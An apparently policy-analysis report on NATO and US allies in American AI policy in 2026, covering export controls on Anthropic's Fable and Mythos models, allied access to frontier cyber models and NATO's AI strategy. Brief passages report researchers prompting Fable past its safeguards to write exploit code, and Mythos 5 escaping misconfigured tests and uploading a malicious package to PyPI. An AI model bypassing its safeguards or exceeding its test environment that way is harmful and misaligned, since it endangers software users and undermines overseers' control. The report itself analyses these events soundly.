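# The role of NATO and other US allies in US-led AI policy and rapid AI advancement

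## What US-led AI policy is and who the allies are

US-led AI policy consists of the US government's decisions on promoting, restricting and exporting artificial intelligence, and the arrangements through which other states follow those decisions or bargain over them. The United States leads because American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems and are subject to American law. These companies also depend heavily on other countries. Dutch machines print the circuits on advanced chips, Taiwanese factories make the chips, and allied governments and firms provide capital, sites for data centres, data and military cooperation. American AI policy therefore strongly affects allied economies and armed forces, and allied governments have some influence over what American companies can build, though how much is disputed.

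### Frontier models in late 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. A government that receives last year's best model this year is getting a useful model but not a frontier one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released their newest models in November 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* reports that they are the same underlying system. Fable is on general sale with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with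 little supervision), which built a prototype operating system in eight days. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. OpenAI's safety ratings matter more to governments than this comparison. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's assessment that the model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a model released to outside customers, its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, which describes the previous Astra, explains that a model at the Critical level can find unknown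 vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely by itself. A defence ministry can use such a model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, but an enemy can also use it to find those weaknesses first.

### What leadership can mean

American leadership in AI can mean having the best models, controlling who may use them, or organising other states so that they buy compatible technology, adopt matching rules and pool their supplies. Politicians and think tanks speak of it without distinguishing between these meanings.

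The US has a strong position in model quality, though *AI innovation*, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a narrowing gap. The US showed its control over access in June 2026, when the administration used export controls (rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals) to close Mythos and Fable to foreigners for some weeks. A few days after it lifted the controls, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington still decides which allies can use the most cyber-capable models. The Atlantic Council's commission on AI argued in *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) that the breadth of the American coalition matters as much as the depth of domestic capability. The commission included executives of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic and other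 firms with products to sell to such a coalition, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it.

China has had some success in organising other states without having the best models or much control over who uses its own. Its models trail the best American ones, but Atlantic Council reports that Chinese open-source models grew from 1.2 percent of use at the end of 2024 to 30 percent in the course of 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. (The brief calls this a share of global AI use, but the data cover only one platform.) Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* also describes Beijing's diplomacy, which includes a pitch to poorer countries built on open-source technology and joint submissions to the United Nations on how to govern it. In exchange, China gives up control, because anyone with enough compute (the chips and data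 centres that AI runs on) can use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, without the developer's consent.

The United States has frontier models and controls access to them, but it has difficulty exercising that control while organising its allies. An ally that has lost access to one model has reason to hesitate before building on the next. Evidence from 2026 on how far this hesitation goes is mixed. According to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. This suggests they still saw something to gain. An executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would profit from allied doubts about American suppliers, told Axios that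 governments would work with the American system where they could and build around the rest.

### Which countries are allies

In this report, a US ally is a state with a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Most are members of NATO, whose 32 members, including the United States, have each promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. In the Indo-Pacific, the United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand. New Zealand is harder to classify because the United States suspended its treaty obligations to the country in 1986 in a dispute over nuclear-armed ships, but the two still share intelligence.

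The AI industry depends heavily on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but Taiwan is a US partner without a defence treaty. The United States ended its defence pact with Taipei in 1980, and American law now provides for arms sales to the island without a promise to fight for it.

Some US allies are also "middle powers", meaning advanced economies with real influence but no frontier AI industry on the American or Chinese scale. France and Japan are examples. Singapore is a middle power without a US defence treaty, and Estonia is an ally that few would call a middle power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful freedom of choice.

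Allied governments deal with Washington through several bodies with different memberships, and no state belongs to all four of the main ones.

| Country | US defence treaty | NATO | EU | G7 | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Canada | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| France, Germany, Italy | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Netherlands, Poland, Estonia | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
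| Norway, Turkey | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Japan | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Australia | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| South Korea | yes | no | no | no | no |
| New Zealand | suspended | no | no | no | yes |
| Ireland | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | no | no |

Their powers differ too. NATO organises collective defence and decides by consensus. The EU, 23 of whose 27 members are also in NATO, can pass laws that bind any company selling in its market, including American ones. The G7 is a forum for the leaders of seven large democracies and the EU, and has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence.

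In the summer of 2026, the dispute over American models reached the G7, the Five Eyes, NATO and the EU. Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă* (2026), a Romanian newspaper's account of reporting by Politico, says that Washington lifted its export controls after talks at the G7 summit in France. Members of the Five Eyes issued an unusual warning that governments must quickly improve their protection against AI-driven cyberattacks. NATO's July summit in Ankara had an official item on "emerging and disruptive technologies", though experts expected the real discussion to happen informally. The EU sent a delegation to the United States to settle the terms of a technology dialogue. South Korea, one of the world's two or three main makers of memory chips, belongs to none of these bodies and has to rely mostly on its bilateral relationship with Washington.

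### What an ally can do in the American system

Some allies are suppliers, most clearly the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print their finest circuits. No American chip designer can get a leading-edge AI chip made without these machines.

Other allies buy American models or host the data centres that run them. Germany waited for much of 2026 to become a customer. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* reports that it sought access to Mythos from the model's announcement in April. Anthropic at first let only a few countries test the model. Hosts have slightly more bargaining power than buyers because data centres are expensive to move.

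Australia is one military partner. Under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United States and the United Kingdom, the three countries jointly develop AI and autonomous systems as well as submarines. NATO is a collective military partner. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November 2026 exercise with help from OpenAI, which was also giving the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI. One exercise is weak evidence of military readiness, and *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes AI adoption across European members as uneven.

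The United Kingdom leads the allies in testing AI models. It was one of the few countries that had access to Mythos at the start, and its government's AI Security Institute examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities. This testing requires the developer's consent. The EU is the main regulator, and its AI Act applies to American companies in its market whether or not they consent. When the US and the EU were preparing their dialogue in July 2026, a Commission spokesperson said EU law was "not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan.

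Most allies have several of these roles at once, and their interests in one can conflict with their interests in another. Germany is a frustrated customer but also a supplier, because the German firm Zeiss makes the optics in ASML's machines. Britain tests American models, buys them and expects to fight alongside the forces that use them, so it has good information about the models but also strong reasons to avoid a quarrel over them.

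### The international pillar of the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out what it wants from these countries in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The document consists of recommendations to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. Two of its three pillars cover domestic innovation and infrastructure. The third, "International AI Diplomacy and Security", sets the goal of turning America's advantage in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance".

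The policy puts exports first. The White House wants to sell the full AI stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join this alliance. The Commerce Department is to collect proposals for complete packages from industry consortia and choose among them. The State Department and federal finance bodies such as the Export-Import Bank then help close deals that meet American security requirements. This plan became the American AI Exports Program. The reasoning is roughly that other countries will adopt AI anyway, and Chinese firms will meet the demand if American firms do not. On this view, the supplier gains lasting influence over the buyer, so the United States should sell widely and soon.

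The middle step of the argument has a precedent. Vivek Chilukuri, commenting on the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025), a collection of notes by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recalls that Huawei often beat Western rivals in mobile networks by bundling equipment with finance and support. The last step troubles allies because it also applies to American suppliers. Chilukuri sees a tension between announcing a goal of "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues more sharply that the administration offers the world a choice between American and Chinese suppliers, with little incentive for allies in particular. The plan's wording supports this reading, since its "AI alliance" is open to any willing country and its export section gives states with a defence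 treaty no advantage over those without one.

The White House instructs the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in international bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The bodies it criticises include the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union. It complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and that these bodies have favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The second complaint must apply largely to allies, since China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD. Michael Depp of CNAS doubts that much changed except the tone. Washington had long been sceptical of binding UN rules on AI and had proposed a non-binding declaration on military AI.

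The plan's sections on export controls place the heaviest demands on allied governments. The administration wants advanced chips to have features that verify their location, closer monitoring in countries from which smugglers might divert them, and new controls on the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines. It also wants allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", that is, sell to China what American firms no longer may. The penalties it names for those that do are secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States require a licence for goods made abroad if their makers used American technology. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS objects that allies already know this threat well, that controls on foreign firms are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to evade, and that rewards such as faster licensing would achieve more. Her colleague Geoff Gertz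 says that after the administration reversed itself on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allies could not tell which strategy they were supposed to follow.

Nearly all of this concerns chips and the machines that make them, with China as the target. One phrase about joint controls on the "AI tech stack" is broad enough to cover models, but a reader of the export section in 2025 would not have expected the June 2026 controls, which kept American models from the allies that were meant to buy them.

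The remaining task, assessing security risks, falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. It is to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, and to examine Chinese models for back doors. It works with American developers and agencies. On biosecurity, the White House calls cooperation with allies essential so that companies everywhere screen orders for synthetic DNA. It gives allies no part in testing the models, though Britain was testing Mythos within a year.

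## Access to American frontier models

Access to a frontier model means being able to send it requests and use the answers. The trained parameters normally stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the supplier can end access at any time.

Governments want access for different purposes. Commercial access gives any paying customer the general version of a model, with safeguards that block requests the developer considers dangerous. Access for cyber defence goes to vetted organisations and comes with fewer safeguards, because defenders looking for flaws in their own software send much the same requests as attackers. Access for testing lets evaluators examine, often before release, what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. A government that is allowed to test a model may still lack permission to use it to look for flaws in its hospitals' networks.

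Assured access is access, whatever its purpose, that neither the supplier nor its government can withdraw at will. The events of 2026 showed that allies do not have assured access to the newest American models.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale, because the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and chain them into complete attacks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports Anthropic's own figure that Mythos produced working exploits without human help in 72.4 percent of attempts, while the earlier Opus 4.6 almost never did. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, use the model for defence only. This would give them some time to repair widely used software before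 attackers had a comparable model.

Most of these organisations were American, and none was based in the EU, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. The EU still had no access to Mythos in May, and Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that this was no excuse for inaction. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* describes how OpenAI offered the EU GPT-5.5, which British government testers had found about as strong as Mythos on cyber tasks. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos at the start of June. Until then, as far as is publicly known, most allies lacked access because of Anthropic's choice of partners, and no American law required Anthropic to exclude them.

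### The framework for covered frontier models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which introduced the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models belong in it, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under this framework, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with the government to select those partners.

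The order does not mention allied governments. But allied cyber agencies want early access to frontier models for defence, so the joint choice of trusted partners gives Washington a say over their access without a ban.

Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, referring to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. But the order specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless considers the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release. The licensing provision only prevents agencies from using that section to require licences. They keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these ten days after the order.

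### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version, to the general public.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees and did not exempt citizens of allied countries. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern.

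CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Washington had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address shows roughly where a customer is, not their citizenship, and one corporate account can serve staff from dozens of countries. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it therefore also cut off Americans, including the companies that were using Mythos to repair their software.

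Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and acted on it.

### How an export control reaches a model on an American server

Unlike an exported chip, Fable's parameters stayed where they were, but American export law covers more than physical shipments. Sending controlled software or technical information abroad electronically is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call the latter a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country.

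The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* applies both ideas to hosted models. Compliance can cover both the people who log in and any software that automatically passes their requests to the model. A foreign engineer in a Texas office may therefore need a licence to use a coding tool that calls Fable in the background. The firm knows of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

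The exact legal basis is unclear. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive, but neither Anthropic nor Greenberg Traurig names the statute or regulation behind it. The department's usual authority for export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations allow it to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did in 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

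It is doubtful that this authority covers a hosted model. Users receive answers but never hold the parameters or source code, and Commerce Department guidance from 2009 treated computing for foreign customers as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that instructions for exploiting a vulnerability are themselves controlled technology, or rely on its rules against helping foreign military intelligence. Both arguments are much stronger for a Chinese intelligence officer than for an ordinary user in an allied country such as Denmark. Anthropic complied, and the US government withdrew the controls within three weeks, so a court had little time to examine the legal theory.

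The procedure matters to allies at least as much as the statute, because the Commerce Department closed access to two models within hours, by letter and without a notice period. It could presumably send the same letter to OpenAI or Google.

### The American case for restriction

The government had serious reasons to act. Only safeguards kept users of Fable, a public product, from the hacking capabilities of Mythos, and outside researchers had found a way past some of them within days of its release. On 12 June officials could not be sure how wide a gap the technique opened. If it was wide, foreign intelligence services could have used the model at once, and no later fix would have undone their intrusions. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Washington feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries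 of concern. Losing service for a few weeks was a modest harm compared with that risk.

Theft is another concern, and the executive order of 2 June made protecting against it a policy goal. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers without breaking in. Each additional agency with access to Mythos, including an allied one, also adds accounts that a spy could steal. Later events gave some support to the fear that the model itself was dangerous. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* reports that four Anthropic models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library.

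Anthropic disputes the facts of the June case. It gave the task in Amazon's report to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the ban took nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, tested its old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. That claim would be easy to expose if it were false.

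The American case justifies a short suspension while experts examined the report, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict access by nationality. A ban on foreigners stops a Polish government analyst but not an American criminal, and it has little effect on a Russian officer with a stolen American account. Any failure of Fable's safeguards would have applied to users of every nationality. The argument for restricting access by nationality is stronger for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, because Washington can more easily vet American organisations and prosecute them for misuse. Even then, it would support vetting allied agencies more slowly rather than excluding them.

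### Evian and the end of the controls

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". On the first evening, several delegations raised the matter with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post reports that these partners could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron also discussed the scheme with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. It was still an idea when the summit ended, but Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress in the coming weeks.

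On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos back.

Reports differ on what led to the reversal. Adevărul, citing Politico, reported that it followed the talks at the G7. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter to Anthropic in which Lutnick gave a different reason, that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government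 computing power for research, earlier access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses.

The evidence favours the safeguards over allied pressure as the reason for the easing. Lutnick gave that reason in writing, and the first easing helped only American organisations, which would be a strange response to allied pressure. Evian may still have made a long ban harder to sustain. Under either explanation, allies are in an uncomfortable position because their governments were not party to the deal between Washington and an American company that restored access to the models.

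Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted in a similar way, with less publicity. OpenAI announced, also on 26 June, that it had delayed the full public launch at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. As far as is known, the government did not use an export order. It also did not use the new voluntary framework, which was not due until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Allies have much less to protest against when the government quietly makes a request to a company before launch than when it publishes a ban.

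### Access for European cyber agencies

Access widened in the second half of the year, mostly through company programmes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received OpenAI's cyber models in July after months of approaches, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. It got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch in September. ENISA got Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and by then Anthropic had a newer version that ENISA did not have.

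ENISA probably got access to Mythos mainly because Brussels had been negotiating for it. Anthropic made its offer in June, before the EU's AI Act gave the European Commission the power, on 2 August, to request access to models that pose systemic risks. Punto Informatico presents ENISA's access as an early use of that power, and the law may have added some pressure.

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, also covers France's cyber agency ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland. In November, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO's communications agency was using Daybreak too.

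ENISA and CERT-EU, the cyber emergency team of the EU's institutions, have published results from running several frontier models over the code of 27 software projects. The models flagged 220 potential problems. Libero's *La Nato arruola l'intelligenza artificiale di OpenAI contro gli hacker* reports that the projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of these and confirmed 84, about 95 percent. That is a very low rate of false alarms for automated code review. The rate may not hold for the other 132, particularly if the maintainers began with the clearest cases, and the figures do not show how many flaws the models missed or how many a cheaper tool would have found.

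In a separate check with an OpenAI model, ENISA found four vulnerabilities. The most severe, rated 8.8 out of 10, was in a program for tracking vulnerabilities and could have let an attacker reuse an old account-recovery link to reset a user's password and take over the account. Poland's CERT Polska found six more in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Its researchers directed the work and checked each finding on real equipment, and MikroTik has since released fixes, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). This work helped repair software that European institutions depend on, but it relied on models that Washington had shown in June it could withdraw.

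### The dependence argument

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney drew the general lesson two days after the ban. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to diversify after such a warning, according to Fortune (2026). The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models are becoming necessary for national security, above all for cyber defence.
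2. American companies supply the best of them.
3. Washington can withdraw them from foreign users.
4. The security of US allies therefore rests on American discretion.

There is good evidence that AI is changing cyber defence. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit a new vulnerability an average of seven days before a patch exists. According to Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The rise suggests that defenders with models like Mythos find flaws they used to miss. By December, OpenAI's models had beaten Britain's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking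 test in five hours* (2026).

It is less clear that defenders need the very best model. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but the project accepted only one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing and that all modern AI models are good at this work. Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that other AI tools had already removed a few hundred bugs from curl. The case supports the view that defenders need AI, but weakens the argument that they need Mythos.

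Fixing software vulnerabilities can be harder to scale up than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 vulnerabilities to open-source projects, and some projects had asked it to delay further reports until they had dealt with the existing ones. An ally that already knows of more flaws than it can fix gains more from extra engineers than from a better model. But once attackers have a frontier model, the ally needs one too, because attackers can then find flaws that the ally's weaker tools miss.

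It is hard to dispute that American companies supply the best models in 2026. An action plan published by the Council of the EU calls advanced cyber capabilities a "critical asset" and acknowledges that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the Union. ENISA expected in July that open-weight models might reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community (2026). On this estimate, losing access to American models would deprive allies of up to about a year's advantage. That is tolerable for most purposes, but in cyber defence, hostile states could acquire such models during those months.

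Having several American suppliers protects an ally from one company's refusal, but offers little protection from the US government, which all these companies obey. When Anthropic left out the EU in the spring, Brussels could turn to OpenAI. In June, however, the US government was restricting the newest models of both companies at once.

Washington has also shown that it can withdraw a model, but the episode raises doubts about how freely it could do so again. The ban cut off American customers along with foreign ones and lasted less than three weeks. It also hurt the reputation of American suppliers. Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security managers around the world had become wary of depending on models that can be withdrawn. Washington is trying to sell American AI to its allies, so it has reason to avoid a repeat. These drawbacks will shrink, however,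 if developers learn to verify nationality, because Washington could then block foreigners without cutting off Americans.

Allies depend on US decisions only for access to the newest capabilities, for perhaps a year at a time, and much of their cyber defence does not need those capabilities. Developers also decide who gets access. Anthropic's choice of partners kept Mythos from the EU for about two months in the spring, considerably longer than the ban lasted.

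This dependence grows with use, because losing a tool that runs every day is worse than never having had it. ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor the EU's institutions continuously. If any of these models are American, another order like the one in June would interrupt that monitoring, and a contract would not prevent this because the supplier must obey its government. European hosting rules do not solve the problem either. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told Clubic that France's certification for secure cloud services reduces the risk of a remote "kill switch" but cannot guarantee access to the technology if a foreign government blocks its export.

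## What NATO can and cannot do about AI

The dispute over American models was still recent when NATO leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, but NATO had little power to settle it. NATO has only the tasks and powers its members have agreed to give it, and its core tasks are collective defence, crisis management and security cooperation with partners. Its members have kept authority over companies, trade and civilian technology, except for the powers that EU countries among them have given to the EU.

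### How NATO decides and what it can pay for

Every NATO member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, which decides without voting. Members consult until nobody objects, so any one of them can block a proposal. This protects small countries and gives weight to decisions that all 32 members accept. It also prevents NATO from adopting a policy on American AI models if the United States opposes it.

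NATO influences national armed forces mainly through standards and planning. A NATO standard might specify a calibre of ammunition or a format for exchanging data. Each government chooses whether to adopt it, and most do because their forces have to fight together. In the defence planning process, NATO gives every ally targets for the forces and equipment it should provide, and the allies review one another's progress.

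Members also pay into common budgets, which totalled about €4.6 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.3 percent of what they spent on defence. These budgets fund headquarters, shared networks and some infrastructure. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs much of the technology, and allies can use NATO agencies to buy equipment jointly. NATO can therefore buy AI for its own commands, but national governments buy nearly everything their soldiers use.

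NATO has no authority over AI developers. It cannot fine a company or make one submit a model for testing or delay a release. As a customer, it can ask for contract terms, but the company can refuse them.

### The AI strategy and its principles

Allied defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021. The public has only a summary, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out at the time. In that summary, NATO calls itself the transatlantic forum for AI in defence and security, and acknowledges that companies and universities lead the technology's development. It promises regular high-level talks with technology companies, and it sets out six principles of responsible use for the AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying:

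- Lawfulness: development and use comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use appropriate judgment and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: the people concerned can understand the system appropriately and review its methods and sources.
- Reliability: the system has explicit, well-defined uses, and NATO or national authorities test its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life.
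- Governability: operators can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

The principles are a baseline and do not override existing national obligations. Words like "appropriate" leave each government a lot of room to interpret them, which probably helped all of them agree.

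The reliability principle is hard to apply to frontier models. An image-recognition program that looks for tanks has one use, and engineers can measure how often it is wrong. A staff officer might use a frontier model both to summarise reports and to compare plans of attack. Engineers learn little about how well it does the second task by testing it on the first, and the supplier may replace the model before they finish testing.

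NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in Washington in July 2024, about twenty months after the release of ChatGPT. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes generative AI as a top priority of the strategy and notes that NATO again published only a summary. The revision distinguishes narrow AI from multi-purpose frontier models, and NATO calls it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. Allies also agreed to include measurable steps on AI in the defence planning process. These steps could have more effect than the principles, because governments have to account to each other for their targets.

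The revised strategy does address safety. NATO describes the concerns about new AI technologies as significant, particularly for military use, and wants an alliance-wide system for testing and certifying military AI. It also admits that it needs to know more about public and private AI safety bodies. But the tests are meant to show whether a military application is safe to use, and the strategy does not cover whether a developer should train or release a model.

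Access gets even less attention. NATO hopes that working with industry will help allies safeguard access to "vital components". But the summary does not cover the possibility that a supplier's government might withdraw a model, which few people in 2024 had reason to plan for.

### The review board, the accelerator and the fund

In October 2022 defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the six principles into practice. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO describes this as a process standard, meaning it covers how a team develops and checks a system but sets no score the system must reach.

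Progress on the standard seems to have been slow. Work began in February 2023, and *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated in July 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard without announcing it.

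Even a finished standard would bind only NATO's own bodies, whose project leaders assess their own compliance with the principles. National governments could choose whether to use it. The board's terms also require it to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption, and its published functions do not include blocking purchases.

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is one of two other bodies that support young companies. It runs competitions in which firms propose solutions to defence problems, and gives the winners access to advisers and test sites. It chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants for its first group in 2023. By March 2024 its network had 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 allied countries. NATO wants to use the test centres for its AI testing.

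The NATO Innovation Fund is a €1 billion venture capital fund that invests in start-ups whose products have both civilian and military uses. Twenty-four allies put up the money, not including the United States, Canada and France. According to the fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026), its managers consider safety, security and responsible development when they choose and monitor companies.

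These programmes can help a small Estonian drone company find military customers, but they are far too small to create a rival to OpenAI. AI is only one of nine technology areas NATO concentrates on. In September 2026 OpenAI alone committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026), nearly as much as 24 governments put into the whole fund.

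### The purchase of Maven

NATO's largest known step in using AI was buying a NATO version of the Maven Smart System, which the US military already used, from the American company Palantir. NCIA and Palantir completed the deal on 25 March 2025. The customer was Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium.

Maven collects information from satellites, intelligence reports and other sources, analyses it and displays the result to commanders. It can also suggest courses of action. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting, planning and faster decisions among Maven's uses and says the system includes large language models. NATO did not disclose the price. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that 20 to 50 soldiers using Maven can analyse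 battlefield data that would otherwise occupy hundreds or thousands. These figures do not show how often the analysis is right.

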